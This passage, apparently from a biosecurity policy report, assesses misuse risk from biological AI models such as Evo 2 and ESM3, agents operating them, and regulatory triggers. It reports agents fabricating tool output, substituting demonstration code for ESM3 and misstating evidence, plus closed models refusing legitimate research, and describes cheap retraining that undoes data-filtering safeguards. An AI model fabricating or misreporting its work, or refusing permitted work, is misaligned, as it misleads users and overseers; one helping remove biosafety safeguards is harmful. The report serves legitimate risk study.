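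Some direct tests are still practical. An assessor can compare a model's predictions with published laboratory measurements without creating a new hazard. Most of the evidence on Evo 2 comes from tests like this.

### More capable actors and worse outcomes

AI can increase the danger of biological attacks by raising the number of capable actors or the severity of the worst outcome. Sandbrink linked chatbots mainly to the number of actors and design tools mainly to severity, but expected that design tools could also raise the number of capable actors if their designs one day worked without laboratory testing. Severity matters even for governments that already have large laboratories. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, told 80,000 Hours that people should worry about AI helping even the Russian state build something worse than anything seen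 so far.

The two effects multiply. A simple model of the expected number of deaths per year is

expected deaths = annual probability of an attack that causes an epidemic × average deaths per epidemic

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic:

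12,000 ÷ (0.010 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million

If a design tool doubled the deaths per epidemic, it would add about 2,100 expected deaths a year at the lower probability and about 14,000 at the higher one. A design tool therefore becomes more worrying as chatbots improve, even if nobody changes the tool. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the inputs come from historical cases and expert judgement, but expected deaths still equal the probability of an epidemic multiplied by the deaths it would cause.

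Today's biological models probably enable few additional people to cause harm, because using them takes programming and scientific knowledge. That could change as language model agents learn to run these tools. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can begin to do so. For now, assessing a protein or DNA model mostly means judging how severe the harm from its misuse could be.

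### Capability-based assessment

A capability-based assessment rates a model by what it can do, whatever its size or label. Smith and colleagues, who wrote for CLTR, recommend starting from published papers and interviews with experts instead of live tests. Combined with some details from Halstead's similar proposal, the method goes roughly like this:

1. Sort biological tools into groups according to what they do.
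2. List the capabilities that could contribute to misuse, and judge how much risk each would add.
3. Search the scientific literature, and ask experts, for evidence that existing tools have these capabilities.
4. If a high-risk group remains poorly understood, have specialists red-team tools in it.
5. Turn what they learn into automated tests for later models, if the tests wouldn't themselves spread dangerous knowledge.
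6. Repeat the exercise regularly.

In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, the same CLTR team proposed that the British government run such assessments. The method takes few enough resources to cover hundreds of tools, and reading papers doesn't create new hazards. Halstead would still keep the results private because a list of dangerous capabilities could help people who want to cause harm.

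Its main weakness is that it depends on what developers publish. It can't reveal much about a drug company's private model, and a published paper normally describes a finished model that is often already public. Developers also tend to report what a model does well for medicine, so an assessor has to infer what else the same ability could be used for.

### The Global Risk Index

RAND Europe, a research institute, and CLTR applied this approach in the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes the stages. The team defined eight categories, which include protein engineering, genome design, predicting the properties of pathogens, and planning experiments. It found 1,131 tools and chose 57 of the most advanced for detailed assessment. (Chan and colleagues give the first number as 1,107 but agree on the 57.)

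The team scored each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability. It also mapped where tools could contribute along the "risk chain", the series of steps between a harmful intention and actual harm. The scores then went into a composite that put each tool in one of three groups:

| Group | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Action recommended ("Red") | 13 | 23% |
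| Consider action, case by case ("Amber") | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

The counts for the top two groups come from RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The team deliberately picked advanced tools, so the share it found dangerous, 23%, can't be generalized to all biological AI tools. Availability is part of the score, which makes an open tool more likely to be placed in the Red group. The eight open tools in that group therefore don't show that dangerous tools are especially likely to be open. Chan and colleagues report that the analysis found no correlation between misuse-relevant capabilities and accessibility. This is probably the more useful finding, because it suggests that developers of the riskier tools weren't holding them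 back.

How an assessor combines the scores can matter as much as the scores. On a hypothetical scale from 1 to 5, a nearly harmless tool that anyone can download gets 1 for capability and 5 for availability, and a moderately worrying tool with some restrictions gets 3 for both. Averaging gives both tools a 3. Multiplying gives the first a 5 and the second a 9, which seems more accurate, since public access to a harmless tool isn't a problem.

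A developer can't look up a model in the index because it doesn't name the 57 tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a precaution against misuse. They also note that protein engineering had the most tools needing immediate action. RAND is building a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, that will track new tools continuously. It will include a calculator that estimates a model's risk from the characteristics and release plans a developer enters. RAND says the estimate won't serve as a safety certificate.

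### How many biological models have safeguards

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and reports documented safeguards for only 3.2% of them. The database includes leading chatbots, which raise the overall figure because 95% of them had safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models.

That 1.4% amounts to about 17 models. Roughly 11 of them used some safety technique after the main training, about six filtered their training data, and one checked requests or outputs during use, the most common safeguard among chatbots. Risk assessments before release were also rare, reported for 2.5% of all the models. Evo 2 was among the few biological models whose developers reported both an assessment and tests for dangerous capabilities.

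Epoch AI used AI to extract most of the data, but staff checked every safeguard the AI reported. The survey may therefore have missed some safeguards, but it is unlikely to include many that don't exist. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, describes an earlier Epoch AI survey that found safeguards in fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. The two surveys covered different kinds of models, so the slightly higher figure in the later one isn't evidence of progress.

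A low percentage of models with safeguards isn't necessarily alarming, because most biological models present little risk. A model that checks the quality of laboratory data, for example, doesn't need a safeguard against making pathogens. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) likewise sets aside many defensive and analytical tools. The important number is how many of the riskiest models have effective safeguards, which neither survey provides. Villalobos and Atanasov do report that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

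### What Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. Eukaryotes include animals, plants and fungi, so the exclusion went well beyond human viruses. The choice of safeguard follows from the decision to publish the model. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can no longer monitor users, block outputs or withdraw access, but every copy has the same gap in what the model learned.

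The exclusion worked at first, as Evo 2's failure on proteins from human viruses showed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) compared the abilities of the 7B version before and after further training on the kind of data its developers had left out. Chan and colleagues report that the retrained model gained a modest ability to make predictions about a human virus.

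*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Princeton CITP's summary of the tests, reports a correlation of only about 0.2 between Evo 2's predictions and the measured effects of mutations, where 1 would be perfect. It describes this as far too low for reliable misuse. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done if its developers hadn't excluded any data, so these tests can't show how much of the lost ability came back.

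In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved that problem by training their own models. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, used the design of ESM-2, the predecessor of ESM3, to train models at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some models on the full dataset and others on data without viral proteins, so they could measure how much the exclusion reduced performance.

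For the largest model, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average correlation with laboratory measurements by 0.124 on those proteins and made almost no difference on others, which is what a developer would want. But most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and for several other families the effect was tiny or uncertain.

Further training on the missing data then restored nearly all the lost performance, using less than $100 of computing time even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might be higher for Evo 2 40B, which has 13 times as many parameters and works with DNA. But many university laboratories could afford to remove a safeguard even at a hundred times that cost. They would also need suitable data and the skill to use it, and turning the improved predictions into a weapon would take much more work.

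The evidence on ESM3 is similar. Its developers removed many viral proteins from the open version's training data, yet Chan and colleagues cite red-teamers who got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts. Because those proteins were already known, the result is better evidence that excluding the data did not fully remove the capability than that the model makes the worst outcome worse. Researchers are also trying to make published weights harder to retrain, but Chan and colleagues report that informed attackers have recovered some of the capabilities that one such method was supposed to block.

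Excluding data from training is still worthwhile because it costs little, does almost no harm to ordinary uses, and stops casual users from getting the capability by accident. But an assessor shouldn't assume the capability is out of reach, since extra training could restore it. If anyone can download the model, it makes sense to rate the model as it would perform after some cheap extra training.

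### Whether compute predicts risk

Within one family of models, more compute usually means better predictions. Maiwald and colleagues trained all five sizes on the same number of tokens, so the 3-billion-parameter model took roughly 375 times as much compute as the smallest. The average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements was about 0.2 higher for both viral and non-viral proteins.

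That held for the models trained on the full dataset, but when viral proteins were left out of the data, the same increase in compute raised the correlation on viral proteins by only 0.07. Two models of the same size, trained with the same compute, can therefore differ a lot in the ability that matters for misuse.

Training compute is a worse guide to capability when comparing different kinds of model. AlphaFold 2 was the leading tool for predicting protein structures, and Smith and colleagues estimate that its training used about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Evo 2 40B used about 750 times as much but doesn't predict protein structures. Teran cites a 2025 benchmarking study in which general-purpose DNA foundation models did worse than specialised models at predicting gene activity and finding mutations that alter it. Fine-tuning might close the gap, but it too would add capability with very little compute.

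*ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on viral genomes, measured how well Evo 2 models generate short stretches of genes. The 40B version got a match score of 27.3, compared with 26.9 for the 1B version, even though it took more than 300 times as much compute. On a stricter measure of success, the 40B version did nearly twice as well, though both scores were very low.

The flat *ViroBench* scores are weaker evidence than they seem that compute is unimportant. *ViroBench* tests the models on viruses, and Evo 2's developers left many viruses out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues found that models gain little from scale on material they never saw. The scores may therefore be flat because the exclusion works, though retraining the model on those viruses could undo it.

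Epoch AI thinks data quality and availability limit biological models more than compute does, and suspects that compute may matter even less for misuse. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls compute thresholds impractical for biological tools because these tools need so little compute compared with chatbots. The evidence supports both views. A compute figure is useful for ranking versions of the same model, but it is a poor way to compare a protein model with a DNA model or to rule out risk from a small model.

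Large models also deserve attention because other people build on them. About one in five models in Epoch AI's survey started from an existing model, most often a version of ESM-2. Assessing a popular base model can reveal something about dozens of models built on it.

### The dispute over present risk

Researchers disagree about whether these models are dangerous yet. Peppin and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, reviewed the published evidence on chatbots and biological tools separately and found the case for present risk weak.

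They reviewed four early studies of chatbots, one of which made no comparison with the internet. Two others found no statistically significant benefit over the internet, and the fourth, by Anthropic, reported a "minor uplift" without giving full details. For biological tools, they pointed to unreliable predictions, scarce and expensive data, and the expertise needed to use the results. They knew of no case of anyone using such a tool to cause real harm. They also stressed that information and designs are only early steps. Someone would still have to make, test and spread a biological agent, which takes hands-on skill that people usually learn in a laboratory.

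Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that experts exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, the kind of skill that people supposedly can't put into words. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and conversations with three chatbots from 2024, which they judged to have given accurate guidance for producing a known virus. In their view, tests that assume a lack of tacit knowledge will hold people back create a false sense of security.

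The main disagreement is over what counts as evidence. Brent and McKelvey treat accurate instructions as proof that a model can guide a motivated person. Peppin and colleagues want evidence that people get further with AI than without it, through the whole chain of steps. Accurate instructions are clearly necessary for the danger Brent and McKelvey describe, but a beginner can still fail to carry them out.

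Newer trials support each side in part. In a randomised study of 153 people described by Chan and colleagues, access to chatbots from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, though they made somewhat more progress on intermediate steps. In a 2026 study of tasks done on a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Peppin and colleagues' conclusion that chatbots add little to what the internet offers is now out of date for computer work. Their doubts about laboratory work are better supported, but chatbots have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and a trial of current ones could have a different result.

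Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that existing tests aren't strong evidence that chatbots enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the tests reveal so little. Epoch AI still thinks Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stricter precautions. This seems right, since a lack of proof of danger is a poor reason to skip precautions that impose little burden and guard against a catastrophe.

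Brent and McKelvey tested only chatbots, so none of this directly concerns protein and DNA models. The most important new result on specialised models is that scientists have used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. These viruses don't infect people, but the result weakens the argument that biological tools are too unreliable to design anything that functions as a whole.

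Chan and colleagues know of no published study that has used these tools to design a human pathogen from start to finish. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains that designing a transmissible pathogen is much more complicated than designing a toxic molecule. A dangerous pathogen needs several properties at once, and models have little data from which to learn how those properties interact.

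Peppin and colleagues are probably still right that biological models pose limited risk today, but by a smaller margin than when they wrote. Even so, they recommended focusing on models built for biology instead of on all general-purpose models, which is nearly the opposite of what the company frameworks do.

### A worked assessment of Evo 2

Evo 2 40B is a good model to practise on because its developers published a lot about it. The ratings below are illustrative and aren't RAND's. Another assessor could reasonably disagree with some of them.

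| Question | Evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| What can it predict or design? | Effects of mutations, and new DNA up to whole genomes of bacterial viruses | High |
| How reliable is it? | Generated DNA often lacks the large-scale organisation of real genomes | Moderate |
| Who can get it? | Anyone, because the weights, code and training data are public | High |
| Do the safeguards last? | Excluding data worked at first, but further training can partly undo it | Low |
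| What must the user supply? | Expertise, a laboratory and nearly all the practical work | A lot |
| Does it add capable actors? | It can't explain anything or give instructions | Very little |
| Could it make the worst outcome worse? | Possibly for experts, but nobody has shown this for human pathogens | Uncertain |

The last two answers matter most. Evo 2 does almost nothing for a novice, so it would easily pass a test designed for chatbots. It might save an expert time or suggest designs the expert wouldn't have found, but Chan and colleagues cite work showing that the viable bacterial viruses it designed are close to known ones. On this evidence, a rating of about Amber seems right, because the capability is real and permanently available but hasn't been shown to pose a serious threat to people.

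Small changes in the facts would change the rating. A retrained version of Evo 2 that made reliable predictions about human viruses would belong in the top group. The existing version might also belong there if an AI agent could run it competently for people without training. If Arc Institute had kept the model on its own servers and checked users, the rating for availability would be lower and the safeguards would be much harder to remove. The largest version of ESM3 is offered in roughly this way.

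Only a narrow follow-up would be useful for an Amber model such as Evo 2. Specialists could retrain the model under secure conditions, compare its predictions with existing laboratory data, and share the details only with people who need them. Nobody could recall the copies already downloaded if the results showed that the model was dangerous, so the findings would mostly help Arc Institute decide whether to publish the weights of the next version.

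## When a language model operates scientific tools

Evo 2 can't give a novice instructions, but a general assistant can run it on the novice's behalf. Much of the skill needed to use a biological model is in installing software, preparing data and reading technical output, and language models are getting better at all three. An assessment of either model alone can therefore miss what a person could do with both.

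A language model operates another program by writing text commands. It receives a list of the programs it may use, with a description of the input each one needs. When the model writes a command, ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another command or an answer. A user might ask for a more heat-resistant version of an enzyme and never see these commands. Developers call the software that runs this loop a harness, and call a language model working inside one an agent.

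Connecting a language model to scientific tools has become easy. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, compare the Model Context Protocol, a standard from late 2024, to USB. A developer needs to wrap a protein model in the protocol only once for any compatible agent to be able to use the model.

### Three ways to combine the models

A language model can call a biological model that is a separate program. In the Virtual Lab project, for example, agents used ESM and AlphaFold-Multimer to refine small antibodies. A developer can instead train one model on both text and biological data. A company can also add a chat window to a specialised model so that customers can describe what they want in ordinary words.

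Neither the EU's guidelines nor California's SB 53 discusses these arrangements by name. The answers below are inferences from the EU rules:

| | Language model calls a separate tool | One model trained on text and biological data | Specialised model with a chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules classify | Each model separately | The joint model | The specialised model, and any language model behind the chat |
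| Whose compute counts | Each model's own | All the training behind the joint model | Each model's own |
| Who is the provider | Each model's developer, plus whoever supplies the combined system | The joint model's developer | The company, plus the supplier of any language model it uses |
| Most revealing test | The same tasks with and without the tool | The same tasks on a similar model trained mostly on text | The same tasks through the chat and through the original interface |

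The way a developer connects two models can change their legal category. Suppose the developer of a text model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP lets it call Evo 2 40B. The text model stays below the EU's 10^25 threshold, because nobody adds a tool's training compute to that of the model that uses it. If the developer instead builds Evo 2 into the text model, the European Commission would probably count both:

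8 × 10^24 + 2.25 × 10^24 = 1.025 × 10^25 FLOP

The joint model would then be just inside the range where the Act presumes systemic risk, even if the version with a separate tool could do the same things.

A developer can also use a biological model to score a language model's answers during training. As Cai, Kleist and colleagues point out, the language model then picks up some of what the biological model learned, including its mistakes. But the Commission does not require developers to count the compute of auxiliary models that only score answers.

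When a biology company adds a chat interface to a protein model, the software behind the interface affects how the product is classified. If a simple program turns menu choices into inputs for the protein model, there may be no language model to classify. If the company rents a general assistant to turn users' requests into those inputs, the product is legally much like a language model calling a tool, except that the biology company supplies the system.

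Some combinations of a language model and a scientific tool have no supplier. If someone downloads the open version of ESM3 and connects a coding agent to it, no company has placed that combination on the market. The European Commission can consider a model's access to tools when it decides whether a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic risk tier. This could place the agent's language model in that tier, but it would not change ESM3's classification.

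### Why separate assessments miss the combination

Tests of a language model usually measure what it knows, and they may find that it designs proteins badly. An assessment of a protein model may find that it enables few additional people to cause harm, because using it takes expertise. Both findings can be correct for each model alone but may no longer hold when the language model operates the protein model, because the language model can supply the expertise and the protein model can design the proteins. The assessment of the protein model can also go out of date without any change to that model, as the agents that can operate it improve.

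Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, write that biosecurity assessments have mostly examined language models or biological models in isolation. Policy papers often make the same division. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* (2025) treats chatbots that spread information as a separate threat from design tools that create worse pathogens. It recommends that the US government test advanced design tools. This would help, but the tests could still leave out the language model agent that operates the tools.

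OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and runs code, as having "High" capability in biology, according to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). That rating covered the agent together with general-purpose tools, so it is less informative about what the agent could do with a particular protein model.

Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, published a brief on the interaction between language models and scientific tools on 31 July 2026. It warns that agents could increase the number of capable actors by choosing tools, fixing errors and coordinating several programs, and could also make the worst outcomes worse. The Forum also says agents might approximate a restricted tool from published papers, or help restore an ability that a developer removed by filtering training data. Retraining already takes little computing power,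 so an agent that supplied some of the skill it requires would further weaken data filtering.

The Forum wants evaluators to test agents and biological tools together, including whether an agent can modify or reconstruct a tool. It considers safeguards built into individual tools unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. Monitoring also has to change, because a chatbot's developer can look for a suspicious request, but the warning signs from an agent may be spread over many commands, files and database searches.

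The list is sensible, though the brief calls itself preliminary and draws heavily on expert opinion. It says some developers "may be well-positioned" to run combined tests and that no single organisation can manage the risks alone. That leaves open who would test a combination that neither developer sells.

### Experiments with agents and biological tools

The clearest comparison with and without tools comes from Seo, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *VibeProteinBench*. They gave general language models three kinds of protein task: recognising a protein's properties, improving an existing protein, and designing a new one. Five models then repeated the tasks as agents with access to biological software. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed, first without tools and then with them:

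| Model | Recognising | Improving | Designing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.6 → 84.7 | 56.7 → 60.0 | 7.6 → 12.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.0 → 82.3 | 38.3 → 45.0 | 14.8 → 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.8 → 84.8 | 40.0 → 55.0 | 11.4 → 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.7 → 74.0 | 40.0 → 56.7 | 5.7 → 12.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.1 → 76.2 | 45.0 → 65.0 | 5.7 → 6.2 |

Tools helped every model on every kind of task, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate for new designs doubled. A test without tools would have understated what these models could do. Even so, the best agent failed more than three quarters of the design tasks. The researchers judged the designs by computer, so some of the proteins that passed might not work in a laboratory.

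The same study offers some evidence on joint training. SciReasoner-8B, a language model with scientific training, passed 13.8% of the design tasks without tools. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model of about the same size, passed 2.9%, although the two were equally good at recognising properties. But TxGemma-9B, another specialised model, passed only 3.8%, so scientific training doesn't guarantee an advantage.

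Building a biological model into a language model helps most when the answer isn't in the text. Cai, Kleist and colleagues describe BioReason, which feeds a DNA model's internal representation of a sequence into a language model. When asked to judge from DNA whether a mutation causes disease, the language model alone was right 49% of the time. Adding the DNA model Evo 2 raised this to 80%, while adding a different DNA model raised it to 61%. When the question described the gene and its pathway in words, the language model alone scored 90%, and adding a DNA model made little difference. An evaluator who used only questions with these descriptions would wrongly conclude that the combination adds little.

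Lee and colleagues tested how well seven agents choose and operate biological tools. On multiple-choice questions with 53 possible tools, six of the seven chose a suitable one more than 80% of the time when the question only described a function. Scores fell to roughly 30–70% when the questions described a realistic design problem, partly because some models refused to answer.

The agents then had to run the small open version of ESM3 to redesign a harmless fluorescent protein, with ten attempts for each version of the instructions. The leading closed models could meet all the basic criteria, though not every time, and the best open-weight models were about as reliable. The criteria covered whether the agent used ESM3 properly and handled the data correctly, not whether the protein would glow. The test was also too easy to show which agent was the better designer. Still, it shows that it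 is no longer safe to assume in a risk assessment that using ESM3 takes programming skill.

Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues set a harder exercise, a protein design workflow relevant to biosecurity, and withheld the sensitive details. They ran 15 language models ten times on each of nine tasks. Seven models refused everything. They also gave three of the tasks to 11 human experts, who worked without AI and under time limits:

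| Task | Human experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the work | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running a design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Good scores on separate tasks don't add up to a reliable agent. The researchers suggest estimating success on the whole workflow by multiplying the rates of perfect scores on its eight practical steps. For Gemini 3 Pro, which got four of the steps right every time, the other four give

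0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

or less than 3%. If a knowledgeable person supplied the two steps on which it scored 0.3, the estimate would rise to 30%. The agent would therefore be much more useful to someone with some biological knowledge than to a complete novice. The models in this study are well behind the current ones, so the figures are better read as a minimum.

Other studies compare agents or assisted novices with experts. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on biological tasks done entirely by computer. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the agents matched or beat biologists with PhDs on well-documented procedures, but that results were more mixed where the work needed creativity.

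In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with chatbots averaged 0.778 on one coding task from that benchmark, while novices with only the internet averaged 0.167. The paper's often-quoted figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Chatbots working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a test of assisted people can understate what an agent could do unsupervised. Chatbots did not help on one long virology exercise, possibly because everyone had already received the key scientific paper.

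These gains may not carry over to physical work. In the laboratory trial of 153 novices, chatbots did not significantly affect whether people completed the tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that the participants worked alone over eight weeks and that the chatbots had no safety classifiers, so classifiers can't explain the result.

### How agents misuse specialised models

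Agents can run scientific tools and still use them poorly. Seo and colleagues found that their agents submitted a protein without checking its structure in 55.4% of attempts. In 12.9%, the agent redesigned the target instead of designing something to bind to it. Access to tools also made some basic errors more common. For example, Qwen3.5-397B produced a valid sequence in 99.5% of design tasks without tools but in only 63.3% with them.

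Some agents don't run the tool at all. Several models in the ABLE tests made up the output of a program they hadn't run. In Lee and colleagues' study, Grok 4.3 often wrongly concluded that its computer couldn't run ESM3, and replaced ESM3 with a few lines of ordinary code that it labeled a demonstration.

A correct answer can hide mistakes in how a language model uses a scientific tool. Cai, Kleist and colleagues describe an agent that had to identify the gene affected by a cholesterol-linked DNA variant. It correctly named SORT1 and cited a score from AlphaGenome as evidence, but AlphaGenome had scored two other genes higher. The agent also reported that the variant reduces SORT1's activity, whereas experiments show an increase. An evaluator who marked only the final answer would have credited the agent and AlphaGenome together with an ability they hadn't shown.

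These failures reduce the present risk, but some would be easy to fix. In the ABLE tests, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.29 on running a design tool, largely because it often stopped before finishing. Leaving out those attempts raised its average to 0.97. A harness that told the model to continue might make up much of the difference. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that analyse biological data, therefore treats its results as measurements of a model and its harness together. A test report that names only the model leaves out part of what the evaluators tested.

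### Access and safeguards

Teran reports in the spring 2026 survey for NTI that coding agents have made biological software more accessible than the dedicated scientific agents of mid-2025 did. Interviewees also said that safeguards often block legitimate research. Some experts noticed a pause in efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools, which may reflect caution at Anthropic and OpenAI.

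Lee and colleagues' results support the complaint that refusals hinder legitimate research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused some attempts even with the harmless fluorescent protein. Both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused most tasks involving viral proteins, while open-weight models usually attempted them. Refusals therefore inconvenience users of the leading closed models more than they limit someone willing to use an open one. They may not limit users of closed models much either, since 89.6% of Zhang and colleagues' participants with chatbots gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards.

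Managed access is an alternative. Teran notes that more companies now offer biological design through websites, so customers can use a model without getting its weights. GPT-Rosalind is more restricted, because only approved organisations can use the language model and its connections to scientific tools. The combination can therefore be monitored in one place, even though many different developers made the tools. But access controls can fail. Teran mentions reports that unauthorised people got into Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement, though Anthropic had limited it to vetted partners.

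### SB 53 and harm caused with other software

California's law covers frontier models that developers release for other people to connect to tools. Under the text that CounselStack reproduces, a developer "deploys" a frontier model even if it only makes the model available for combination with other software. But the definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not "materially contribute" to the harm.

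The exclusion doesn't free a developer from responsibility just because a protein model did the difficult part. It may not change the law much, since the main definition already requires a risk that the frontier model will "materially contribute" to deaths, injuries or damage. The exclusion and the main definition both depend on the word "materially", which the definitions don't explain.

Suppose an expert used a protein model to cause a disaster, and a frontier language model only converted a file for them. That contribution probably isn't material, because any programmer or free converter could have done the same. If the language model chose the protein model, ran it and interpreted the results for someone who couldn't do any of this, its contribution probably is material. The case is harder if an expert could have finished without the language model but saved six months by using it. A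 court would have to decide whether speed alone is enough, and whether it matters that the expert could have used a different language model.

The law also disregards information that the public could already get, in much the same form, "from a source other than a foundation model". If an agent passes on a design from the open version of ESM3, the agent's developer might argue that anyone could have got it from ESM3 directly. That argument would work only if ESM3 is not a foundation model, so ESM3's label would matter even though the case concerned the language model. A court might still reject the argument, because a design that nobody had generated before was hardly accessible to the public.

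If the frontier model's contribution wasn't material, the harm falls outside the definition, and the protein model is too small for SB 53 to cover on its own. Comparing people who use the protein model alone with people who use it through an agent would give a court useful evidence. None of the experiments above made that comparison, though Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues propose testing people on the ABLE tasks with and without language models.

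## Choosing what should trigger oversight

A trigger is the fact that brings a model, a company or an activity under a rule. Most existing rules for AI models use training compute as the trigger, often together with a test of generality. Legislators could instead use a model's training data, its test scores, its developer, its users, or what a laboratory orders after using it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends choosing a trigger that fits the purpose of the rule. If legislators want to spare start-ups, they can use company size. If they want to prevent people from misusing a dangerous ability, they should use tests of that ability. They also have to consider how early a trigger can be assessed, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it.

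Suppose the purpose is to prevent a biological catastrophe. Four hypothetical models show how the options differ:

- A frontier assistant, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. A large company sells it to the public, and it can run biological software.
- A video generator from the same company, also trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.
- A DNA model from a non-profit institute, trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, about as many as Evo 2 40B. Anyone can download it.
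- A small protein design tool from a university group, trained with 10^21 operations. Anyone can download it, and specialists think it is unusually good at one task that could contribute to serious harm.

A good trigger would cover the assistant, the DNA model and the protein tool, but not the video generator. A rule against deepfakes would need nearly the opposite coverage.

### Large general-purpose models

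Regulators who focus on large general-purpose models have few companies to watch, and those companies can afford lawyers and testers. Their models can also contribute to many kinds of harm, including biological harm. California's SB 53 and the EU's systemic risk tier both take this approach. Before training starts, developers know roughly how much compute they will use, so their duties can begin early.

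Wang and colleagues generally prefer rules about uses and effects, because a model's size is a poor guide to what people will do with it. They accept rules based on technical measures such as compute under three conditions: a rule about uses would be impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. They think catastrophic risks can justify such rules, since a penalty after the event would come too late.

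A fixed threshold covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the threshold is supposed to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable. But a model doesn't become less dangerous because newer ones are bigger, and by the time the rules stop covering it, many more people can afford to run it.

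The main drawback of this option is that it misses both the DNA model and the protein tool. The California report concludes that governments shouldn't use compute alone, and that it works best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply.

### A biological category with its own threshold

President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. A separate threshold makes sense because leading biological models need far less compute than leading chatbots, and developers can predict whether it will apply to them as easily as with any other compute threshold.

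A good compute threshold is hard to set, though. A threshold of 10^23 covers the DNA model but is a hundred times too high to cover the protein tool. Lowering it to 10^21 would cover between a quarter and a half of the 150 biological models for which the Joint Research Centre had compute figures, and most of those are probably harmless.

A legislature could also drop the numerical threshold. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends that Congress authorise rules for models that fall below the general compute threshold but qualify either by exceeding certain biological capabilities or by "having been trained on biological data". Taken literally, the training-data criterion would cover every academic protein tool and nearly every chatbot, since chatbots are trained on biology papers too. A regulator would have to narrow it a lot.

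### A list drawn up by experts

Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, proposed a narrower approach to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Pannu, a doctor and biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, asked Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) decide which few biological models need oversight. CAISI is the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models, so far only when developers agree to it. Under the proposal, it would:

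1. define "capabilities of concern", much as the government has defined categories of risky laboratory research
2. develop tests for these capabilities, for use before developers build or release a model
3. link the results to safeguards, such as keeping the weights private if a model could reliably design working viruses
4. review the list at least every six months

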